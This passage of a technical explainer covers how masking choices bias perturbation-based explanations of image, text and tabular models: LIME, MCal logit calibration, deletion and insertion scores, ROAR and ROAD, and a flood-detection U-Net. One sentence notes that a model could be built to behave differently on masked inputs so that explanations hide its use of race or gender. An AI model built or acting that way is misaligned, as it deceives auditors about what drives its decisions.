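Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight fill colours, from black and white to pure red and green, using 1,000 masked images per explanation. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared LIME's top-ranked patches by Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two random choices of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, for a similarity of about 0.05. ResNet-50's explanations for different colours agreed barely more than random choices would.

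With dropped tokens, the explanations for ViT-S agreed perfectly because no colour was involved. A better test was to remove the patches that LIME ranked highest and count how many predictions changed. For ViT-S, removing the patches ranked highest in its own explanation changed more predictions than using an explanation made for another network, and removing random patches changed few. For ResNet-50, removing random patches changed about as many predictions as removing LIME's. The black patches were enough to change the prediction wherever they were, so the test could not show whether LIME had found the right ones.

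### Changing the fill, the training or the architecture

Sampled patches and generated infill can reduce the bias by making the edited image look more ordinary, with the drawbacks already described.

Another approach is to train the network on masked images, so that they are no longer out-of-distribution. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, it kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, and LIME's explanations became clearly better than random. The same training hardly changed how ViT-S behaved with dropped tokens, which suggests that it could already handle missing patches. Researchers also retrain networks to test explanations, but an explanation of the retrained network may not hold for the original.

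A third option is to use an architecture that accepts missing features, such as a transformer. Changing the architecture and retraining both require access to the model's internals, which users of a closed model don't have.

### Correcting the logits

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its logits. Their method, MCal, works as follows for a network with m classes:

1. Run the network on many complete inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
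2. Choose a masking rate, such as half of the patches. Mask the inputs at random at this rate, run the network again and record the list of logits z for each.
3. Fit an m by m matrix W and a list b of m numbers, so that the corrected logits Wz + b give high probability to the classes recorded in step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other masking rates. This produces one calibrator per rate.
5. When LIME or another method masks an input, apply the calibrator for the nearest rate before using the output.

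Step 3 minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(c), where c is the class predicted for the complete input and p(c) is the corrected probability of that class for the masked input.

Suppose a masked scan with a visible tumour has a logit of 1 for "tumour" and 2 for "healthy", so the probability of "tumour" is 0.27. A masked scan of a healthy brain has logits of −2 and 2, for a probability of 0.02. If the calibrator adds 2 to every "tumour" logit and leaves the "healthy" logits unchanged, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.12, and both predictions are correct.

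This works because the two scans still have different logits. If masking had made the logits identical, no calibrator could separate the scans, so MCal can only correct errors in how the logits translate into a class. Sridhar and colleagues conclude from its success that missingness bias is often a superficial effect in the network's output that can be corrected without retraining the network.

The fit is also easy to compute. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and the corrected logits are linear in W and b, so the objective is convex in W and b. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, and gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor solution. In their tests, fitting took at most five seconds. Convexity doesn't guarantee that the resulting explanations are faithful, however.

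A calibrator for m classes has m² + m parameters. That is 20 parameters for the four classes of brain scan, but about a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where the calibrator could overfit. Using only the diagonal entries of W reduces the ImageNet count to 2,000.

### Scans, exam questions and tables

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on three kinds of medical data: images classified by a vision transformer, exam questions answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tables classified by XGBoost, a system of decision trees. For the unchanged models, they replaced features with black patches, a placeholder word or the column average. The figures below are KL divergences, so lower is better.

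| Data | Unchanged model | Different replacement | Retrained | Built-in handling of gaps | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue images | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA exam questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA exam questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
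| PhysioNet table | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart rate table | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

For two equally common classes, a divergence of 0.118 would mean a shift from 50:50 to about 26:74, and one of 0.0074 would mean a shift to about 44:56. MCal has the lowest figure in every row except brain scans, where the figure for retraining is about a tenth of MCal's.

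The comparison somewhat favours MCal, which has a separate calibrator for each masking rate, while the retrained model must handle all of them. A single calibrator usually did worse than retraining, and retraining for longer sometimes beat MCal too. The results column for different replacements also covers only simple ones, such as the average colour for images and deletion for words, so it provides little evidence about inpainting. For tabular data, the paper describes both the original and the alternative replacement as the column average, which leaves the differences between their results unexplained.

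Masking the transformer's attention to missing patches worked well on photographs in the study by Jain and colleagues, but it barely reduced the bias on two sets of medical images and slightly increased it on brain scans. One reason may be that these figures average over masking rates up to 15/16. At the highest rates, so little of a scan is left that much of the shift could reflect lost information. Sridhar and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the images and on the architecture.

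XGBoost accepts missing values directly, but using this option roughly doubled the bias on one table and nearly tripled it on another. A built-in missing-value marker may be of little use if training on the data did not require the model to learn what the marker means.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, also correct the outputs instead of the network, using a method called ReCalX that recalibrates the probabilities. They find that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the edited inputs used for explanations, and prove that this lowers the quality of the explanations. According to Sridhar and colleagues, ReCalX corrects the model's confidence, whereas MCal corrects the shift towards particular classes.

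### Which model does the corrected explanation describe?

MCal keeps the original weights, so it avoids the main objection to retraining. Its only information about the masked image is the original network's logits. But the relevance scores describe the network together with the calibrator, which has also learned from the data.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the corrected output equals the probability, based on the masked input's logits, that the complete input would have received a given class. If 70 per cent of the masked scans with certain logits came from scans labelled "tumour", the ideal output is 0.7, whatever the uncorrected network predicts. The target remains "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour. MCal is thus a restricted version of the network that Frye and colleagues trained to estimate conditional averages, and its scores become less true to the model and more true to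 the data.

If removing a patch doesn't change the network's logits, the patch's attribution is zero under a single calibrator. With a separate calibrator for each masking rate, it can be nonzero. Suppose that the calibrator for 7 masked patches out of 16 adds 1.0 to the log-odds of "tumour" and the one for 8 adds 1.2. If this patch is the eighth one removed, the log-odds rise by 0.2, and the patch appears to be evidence against a tumour.

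Calibration does not always change the ranking of the patches. Suppose a single calibrator multiplies the log-odds by a positive number and adds a constant. In a least-squares fit to the log-odds, as in LIME, the constant changes only the intercept, and every patch's score is multiplied by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the calibrator mixes the logits of several classes, or if the explanation uses probabilities.

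Sridhar and colleagues report that calibration improved LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans. They measured sufficiency, the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the top-ranked patches remain. The calibrator is trained to make predictions on masked scans match those on complete ones, so this fall should shrink even if the ranking is no better. In their examples, LIME also gave less weight to patches at the border of the scan, where a tumour is unlikely. This is encouraging because the maps look more sensible, but they may not be more accurate, since the network could have learned to use the border.

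Whether to correct the outputs depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor who wants to know which tissue led to a diagnosis doesn't need to know how the network responds to black squares. An engineer might, because a damaged scan could contain a black band, and the hospital would then receive the network's uncorrected output. Someone could also build a model to behave differently on masked inputs, so that explanations hide its use of attributes such as race or gender.

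### Removing a word from a sentence

Jain and colleagues remark that removing words from a sentence is easy compared with removing objects from an image. But the shortened sentence may be one that nobody would write, or it may have a different meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", which reads naturally but means the opposite.

Many methods instead replace the removed token with a special one, so the sentence keeps its length. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, tried this on the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with the padding token, which normally fills up short sentences, lowered the probability to 0.890, so the comma counts as 2.5 bits of evidence for a positive review.

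They instead applied prediction difference analysis with conditional sampling. BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words, supplies the candidates for the gap and their likelihoods. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a likelihood of only 0.2 per cent there, so this replacement lowers the weighted average by about 0.001.

Text has an advantage over images here, because the candidate replacements for a token form a finite list. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and one could try them all. Kim and colleagues skipped every candidate with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000. This left an average of 791 runs per position, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full list. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 took 33 runs and gave a correlation of 0.993.

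Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when the padding token was used. Lower scores are desirable for neutral words, but part of the difference may only mean that the words were predictable, as with patches of sky.

This kind of score compares a word with its possible replacements. In a review calling a film a "bit disappointing", the word "bit" counted as evidence against the negative class because alternatives such as "very" would have made the sentence harsher. Replacing the word with the padding token instead removed this effect.

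The scores also depend on the language model that supplies the words. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, it became better at predicting words such as "film" and "movie". In their example, the relevance of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier had not changed. They count the lower scores as an improvement because neither word expresses an opinion.

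### Training on sentences with words missing

Sampled words did much worse in a later comparison. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random from film reviews and from pairs of sentences whose logical relation a classifier had to judge. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and compared five ways of removing a token:

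- delete it and close the gap;
- replace it with BERT's mask token or its equivalent;
- set its internal representation to zero;
- block the other tokens' attention to it;
- average over replacements sampled from a language model.

The loss of accuracy served as a sign of how far the edited sentences lay from the training data. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. On film reviews, BERT lost up to 10.45 points more accuracy with zeros than with mask tokens. RoBERTa lost up to 4.72 points more with deletion than with blocked attention. Replacing words with sampled ones was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

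Accuracy is a doubtful measure when removed words are replaced with samples from a language model. A model that has to reconstruct a review from a fifth of its words may write an ordinary review with the opposite verdict. If the classifier then labels the new text correctly, its answer is counted as an error because it doesn't match the original review's label. Kim and colleagues replaced at most 20 per cent of a sentence in their tests, because BERT's predictions get worse when too many words are missing.

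Hase and colleagues also question the usual argument against out-of-distribution inputs. They point out that, for a given trained model, replacing the features is undoubtedly what made the output fall. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been normal means asking about a different model. They object to these inputs instead because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

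They illustrate this with a classifier trained to rate single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with the mask token and subtracts the new output from the original. The mask token never appeared in training, so the new output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Two equally accurate copies of the classifier could therefore give the same word different attribution scores because of these irrelevant details. This criticism is more precise than saying that the input is unusual, and it also applies to black patches.

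Their remedy is to include masked sentences in training. For every sentence in a batch, they add a copy with the same label but only 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six sets of texts. On masked sentences, it rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

Training on masked sentences also revealed that some explanations had looked too good. When the ordinary BERT was given only the best few words that a search found in each sentence pair, it was on average 1.65 points more confident than with the full text. After the masked training, the best subsets left it 14.16 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme with fragments of a kind it was not trained on.

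This method trains the model that people will use, so the explanation and the decision come from the same weights, unlike when a network is retrained only to explain it. But the training has to happen before the model goes into service, and the method doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained. It also may not always work. In tests by Sridhar and colleagues, further training on masked questions slightly increased Llama's bias on MedQA.

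### Large language models

Most current language models generate text one token at a time, using only the tokens that came before, so unlike BERT they never learn to fill a gap from both sides. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that these models have no trained baseline, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information. The paper instead explains a diffusion language model, which learns by predicting masked tokens at every position. For that model, the mask token means "no information at this position", which is close to what Sturmfels and colleagues wanted from a baseline.

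*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and claims that this removes the word's meaning without out-of-distribution effects. That would be true of a model trained with such a token, but the example of the single-word classifier suggests it is not true of a model trained without one.

Papers from August and September 2026 used the mask token, whitespace and padding as replacements, so there is no agreed way to remove a word from a prompt. *DMDIntel* (2026) tests its explanations by replacing important tokens with whitespace. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, replaces question words with padding tokens and blurs parts of the image.

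*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids using a placeholder by comparing the probability of the model's response with and without knowledge of one prompt token. Language models don't directly output the second probability. One could in principle compute it by trying every token in that position and averaging the response probabilities, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to the resulting prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take 100,000 runs for each position.

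Even simple removal takes a lot of compute for long prompts, since every removal needs another run of the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) therefore trains a predictor that uses the model's attention weights to estimate the effect of removing tokens. This saves time, but the predictor is trained on the effects of real removals, so it will also reproduce any bias in those effects.

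MCal can be applied to a closed model only if the provider returns logits, which many don't. Sridhar and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o-mini with selected exam questions. In one question about cancer drugs, calibration raised the relevance score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning with one of the drugs, and lowered that of "suprapubic", which only describes a location. They say that medical experts would still have to confirm that the new scores are better.

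## Ranking explanation methods by deletion: the baseline decides the winner

Nobody knows the correct relevance map for a deep network's decision, so researchers who propose an attribution method often support it with a deletion or insertion score. Computing these scores also involves removing parts of the image, so they depend on what replaces those parts.

### Two curves and the area under each

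Petsiuk and colleagues compute the deletion score as follows:

1. Run the network on the original image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the N most relevant remaining pixels to zero, run the network again and record the new probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probabilities against the share of pixels removed, from 0 to 1. The area under this curve is the deletion score, and lower is better.

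The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels N at a time, beginning with the most relevant. The score is again the area under the curve, but here a higher value is better.

Suppose an image has four regions, A to D. One map ranks them A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, C, B, A. The table shows the probability of the class as the test removes regions in each order.

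| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | All | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area for the first map is

0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.325

The first map has the better score. If insertion uses the same fill, restoring A first produces the second row in reverse (0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9), so the first map's insertion score is 0.70. Whenever insertion and deletion share a fill, a map's insertion score equals the deletion score for the reverse ranking.

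Petsiuk and colleagues use different fills for the two tests. A blurred starting image has no sharp edges around the restored pixels, and it gave every method a higher insertion score. For deletion they chose a constant, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region showed. On ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50, they obtained these scores:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
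|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE came first in the two tests. But Petsiuk and colleagues designed both RISE and the tests, and RISE also removes pixels by setting them to zero.

### The test has the same weakness as the methods

A deletion test, like occlusion or LIME, requires a rule for replacing the removed pixels. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give the example of an aerial photograph to which a network assigned "agricultural land" a probability of 0.90. When they covered part of the farmland with a black patch, the probability rose to 0.99, and with most of the image black it was still 0.38. That rise would worsen the deletion score of a map that ranked the covered farmland first, even if the network had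 relied on the farmland. Klotz and colleagues conclude that tests of faithfulness have the same problems as the perturbation methods they evaluate.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much this choice affects the ranking of methods. They computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet-50 and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the test with different baselines. In all, they used 11 baselines:

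- single colours: zero, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the dataset, or the mean colour of the image;
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- versions of the image with scrambled frequencies, which change either the strengths or the positions of the waves that make up the picture.

The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the baseline. A researcher could therefore make a preferred method look better simply by choosing a baseline that favors it. Deletion rankings were just as unreliable for a vision transformer.

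### Why insertion looks steadier

Insertion rankings for the ResNet-50 were much more stable across the same 11 baselines, but Picard and colleagues do not take this stability as a reason to trust the rankings. They estimated how far each edited image was from the training data by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

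The scores for RISE suggest why. If the probability fell from 1 to 0 in a single step during deletion, a score of 0.108 would mean that it fell once about 11 per cent of the pixels were gone, so the whole score would come from nearly complete photographs. If the probability jumped from 0 to 1 during insertion, a score of 0.727 would mean that it jumped once about 27 per cent of the pixels were restored. Almost a third of that score would come from images in which more than half the pixels are still baseline. Real curves are smoother, but the contrast between the tests is similar.

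Picard and colleagues argue that insertion favours whichever method most quickly makes the image familiar to the network, whatever the baseline. A stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images rather than which map is faithful. The insertion rankings were also somewhat less stable for the vision transformer.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) likewise prefers deletion to insertion, because deletion starts from the real image and insertion starts from an arbitrary one. It adds that insertion favours spread-out maps, while deletion favours sharp ones. This would help explain why RISE does well at insertion and the paper's own method does best at deletion.

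### Two pixels and a sign error

Picard and colleagues also examine a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ plus a constant, for which they can calculate the best possible ranking. They score each ranking by adding up the outputs after each removal instead of computing an area, and the lowest total is best.

In the first proposition, the test sets removed pixels to zero, and the best ranking sorts the pixels by wᵢxᵢ. Occlusion and integrated gradients, both with a zero baseline, produce this ranking, as do RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input.

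According to the second proposition, if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, the best ranking sorts the pixels by the weight wᵢ alone. The plain gradient gives this ranking, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

Take w = (1, 2), x = (0.9, 0.1) and a constant of zero, so that the output is 1.1. The noise has a mean of 0.5. Removing each pixel changes the output as follows:

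| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Add noise, on average | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The first pixel causes the larger change when the test sets pixels to zero, and the second causes the larger change when it adds noise. But the changes also differ in sign. Adding noise raises the output here, while the lowest total wins the deletion test. With noise, removing x₁ first gives average outputs of 1.6 and 2.6, for a total of 4.2, and removing x₂ first gives 2.1 and 2.6, for a total of 4.7. The order with x₁ first therefore wins, contrary to the second proposition.

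The mistake is in the last step of the proof. A pixel removed early contributes its noise to more of the outputs in the sum, so when the weights are positive, removing the pixel with the largest weight first gives the highest total, not the lowest. The proposition would hold if the test subtracted the noise, or if it measured the size of the change regardless of direction. The proof of the first proposition also drops a minus sign, but its conclusion is correct.

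The broader claim holds despite the error. If a deletion test on a linear model replaces each removed pixel with a constant b, the best ranking sorts the pixels by wᵢ(xᵢ − b), which is their relevance under occlusion with the same baseline. No method can therefore beat occlusion with baseline b on this test.

The winner can also change between two ordinary colours. Keep the weights at 1 and 2, but let x = (0.9, 0.6):

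| Fill | Total with x₁ removed first | Total with x₂ removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 |
| Grey (0.5) | 1.7 + 1.5 = 3.2 | 1.9 + 1.5 = 3.4 |

The map that ranks x₂ first wins when deleted inputs are replaced with black, and the map that ranks x₁ first wins when they are replaced with grey. Both results are correct, because each winning ranking lowers the output fastest for the fill used.

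The uniform noise in the experiments replaces the pixels instead of being added to them, so the second proposition doesn't describe it.

### A baseline made for one network

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information and keeps the edited image close to the training data. They measure information removal by how far the logits fall, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing baselines they tested did both well. The more information a baseline removed, the further it moved the image from the training data.

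Even an image consisting only of the baseline, which can look like an empty plain or noisy picture to a person, often contained evidence for some class. A ResNet-50 was tested on several such images and confidently predicted a class for most of them.

They also reject inpainting for these tests. As in the earlier case of wolves in snow, a generator may replace snow with more snow, so a map that correctly ranks the snow first gets a poor deletion score. In another example, one map selected scattered random pixels and another selected a structured region, but the generator restored nearly the same picture for both, so the maps would get similar deletion scores.

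They conclude that the baseline should depend on the network but not on the image, and they compute one by optimisation. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position, or phase. They fix the strengths r at their average over the dataset and adjust the phases φ to minimise

‖h(image with strengths r and phases φ)‖²

where h is the list of values that enters the network's last layer. If all these values reach zero, the logits contain only the last layer's constant terms. The resulting images look very different for different networks.

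This baseline removed information more effectively than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. Part of that success is expected, because the optimisation directly pushes the network's internal values towards zero. The calculation also applies to a complete baseline image, so when the deletion test pastes only part of it into a photograph, the edges between the two could still affect the output. A good trade-off between the two measures also does not show that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct.

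### Retraining after removal

Another approach is to keep a simple fill and train a network to expect it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a relevance map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most relevant 10 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
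3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training images and measure its accuracy on the edited test images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The faster the accuracy falls, the better the attribution method.

Five networks were trained for each setting to allow for random variation. When a random 90 per cent of the pixels were removed from ImageNet photographs, the original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A network retrained on the edited images reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar input.

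Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they had removed the 12 uninformative features.

On ImageNet and two other collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, clearly beat it.

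The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that retraining a series of networks shows more about which features are important in the dataset than about the particular network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

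That argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. In the earlier example, the model uses x₁ and ignores its perfect copy x₂. A faithful map ranks x₁ first, but after x₁ is removed, the retrained model can use x₂ instead, so accuracy doesn't fall. Removing x₂ first doesn't reduce accuracy either, and removing both destroys all the information, whichever is removed first. ROAR therefore gives the faithful map the same score as one that wrongly ranks x₂ first. Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem of redundant features and test several levels of removal to detect it, but no level distinguishes the two maps in this example.

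### Masks that reveal the class

The retrained network can also learn from the holes left by deletion. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the pixels that a good map ranks highest removes the object, but the retrained network can tell from the hole which side it was on. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

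Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the edited image. The mutual information I(x′; C) measures how much the edited image reveals about the class, and it largely determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. Rong and colleagues split it into three parts:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term is the information in the edited image once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information the mask adds once the edited image is known. If every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, the image already shows the mask, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

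The leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. This may explain why some maps did worse than random rankings in ROAR, since a random mask reveals nothing about the class.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting direct neighbours by 1/6 each and diagonal ones by 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

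Rong and colleagues ranked eight gradient-based methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most versus least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most versus least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
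| With versus without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With versus without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so ROAD leaves it out, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The improvement in the second row probably comes from filling the holes with less unusual content. Leakage probably does not explain it, because the original network was not trained on the masks and so could not have learned what their shapes mean.

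Agreement between tests still doesn't prove they are right. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred relevance maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

Song and colleagues found a similar preference even among random masks, which contain no information about the network's reasoning, so blurring need not help by bringing out information already present in a noisy map. They ran ROAR on photographs of birds, removing either random pixels or a single random rectangle. With half of the image removed, the retrained networks were right 71 per cent of the time for the scattered pixels and 28 per cent for the rectangle. Removing one large block destroys more information than removing scattered pixels whose neighbours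 remain. ROAR therefore favours compact masks, whether or not they reflect the network's reasoning. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, so those methods may have benefited from this preference.

### Subtracting one curve from the other

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, who had earlier extended prediction difference analysis to measure interactions between features, leave the network unchanged. They begin with three gradient or propagation methods whose ranking depends on both the fill and the order of removal:

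| Fill | Most relevant removed first | Least relevant removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from a random training image | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients |
| Inpainting by a diffusion model | LRP, gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, gradient |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output backwards through the network's layers. Changing either what replaces the deleted parts of the input or the order in which they are deleted changes which method ranks first, but changing both restores the original ranking.

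To compare fills, Blücher and colleagues remove regions in random order and average the probability of the original class over all steps. They call the result the R-OMS score, for "reference-out-of-model-scope". It equals the deletion score of a random relevance map. A high value means the network still gives the original class a high probability after many removals, which they take as a sign that its outputs on the edited images are reliable.

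The type of fill affected this score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the superpixels. Results differed even between networks with the same architecture. One ResNet-50 lost confidence quickly as constant patches covered the image, while another, trained on heavily altered photographs, still recognised the class.

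But a high R-OMS score can also mean that the fill did not remove the evidence, for example because a generator restored the missing region from its surroundings. Picard and colleagues would count the same result as a sign that the fill removes information poorly.

The R-OMS score also helps explain why the two orders of removal disagree. With a harsh fill, a random map might have a deletion score of 0.1, so even a perfect map could improve on it by at most 0.1 when the test removes the most relevant regions first. Removing the least relevant regions first leaves much more room for maps to differ, because a good map can keep the probability high for longer. With a mild fill, removing the most relevant regions first leaves more room.

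Blücher and colleagues therefore combine both orders in the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = (area with the least relevant removed first) − (area with the most relevant removed first)

In the four-region example, the first map's SRG is 0.70 − 0.325 = 0.375. A random map has the same expected area in both orders, so its expected SRG is zero whatever the fill. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 combinations of fill, superpixels and network.

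Picard and colleagues calculated the SRG for 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50, and found that the rankings still depended on the baseline. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues found consistent rankings because their tests had not included fills that remove a lot of information.

The two-pixel model shows why subtraction can't fully solve the problem. If we use the totals in place of areas, the map that ranks x₂ first has an SRG of 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 with the black fill and 3.2 − 3.4 = −0.2 with the grey one. Subtraction cancels an effect that the fill has equally on every map, but here the fill changes which pixel matters more.

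## One flood-detection network, many relevance maps

A radar satellite sends out microwaves, and the brightness of each part of its image shows how much of the signal returned. This makes it easier to work out what replacing part of the image adds to the scene. Open water usually returns little signal and looks dark, so a dark square pasted onto a field resembles a pond.

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, explained a single flood-detection network many times, changing only the shape of the removed region and what replaced it. The network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image to take in its wider context and then enlarges it again to label each pixel, in this case as water or background. The images come from *Sen1Floods11*, a collection of 4,831 radar images from 11 floods. Schlegel and Hänsch used the 446 images that people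 had labelled by hand, with 60 per cent for training and 20 per cent each for validation and testing.

### Relevance when the output is a map

An image classifier gives one probability for "dog". The U-Net gives a water probability for each of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, so the user has to decide which of them to explain. Schlegel and Hänsch explain the pixels that the network labelled as water:

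1. Run the network on the original image and mark all the predicted water.
2. Replace region i and run the network again.
3. At each pixel, subtract the new water probability from the old one.
4. Average these differences over the predicted water, leaving out any pixels inside region i.

As a formula, the relevance of region i is

rᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σ [p(u) − pᵢ(u)]

where p(u) is the water probability of pixel u in the original image and pᵢ(u) is its probability after the replacement. The sum runs over the Nᵢ pixels of predicted water outside the region. The pixels inside it usually change the most, and including them would bias the average.

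Suppose replacing a patch lowers the water probability by 0.2 at 500 nearby water pixels and changes nothing else. The patch's relevance is 0.05 if there are 2,000 water pixels outside it, but only 0.0005 if there are 200,000, even though the local effect is the same. This may partly explain why Schlegel and Hänsch found low scores in images that were mostly water and high scores in images with very little.

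Because the relevance leaves out the region's own pixels, a patch of water can be essential to its own label and still have negative relevance. This happens when replacing the patch makes the network more confident about the water around it. If the region covers all the predicted water, as a large window could with a tiny pond, Nᵢ is zero and the relevance is undefined.

### Size and shape of the region

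Schlegel and Hänsch used square windows of three sizes, moved by either their full width or half of it, and superpixels of similar size. In this part of the study, the fill was always the mean value of the background pixels. The number of runs per map follows from the size and stride:

| Window width | Share of the image | Runs without overlap | Runs with half-width steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 1/4,096 | 4,096 | 16,129 |
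| 32 pixels | 1/256 | 256 | 961 |
| 128 pixels | 1/16 | 16 | 49 |

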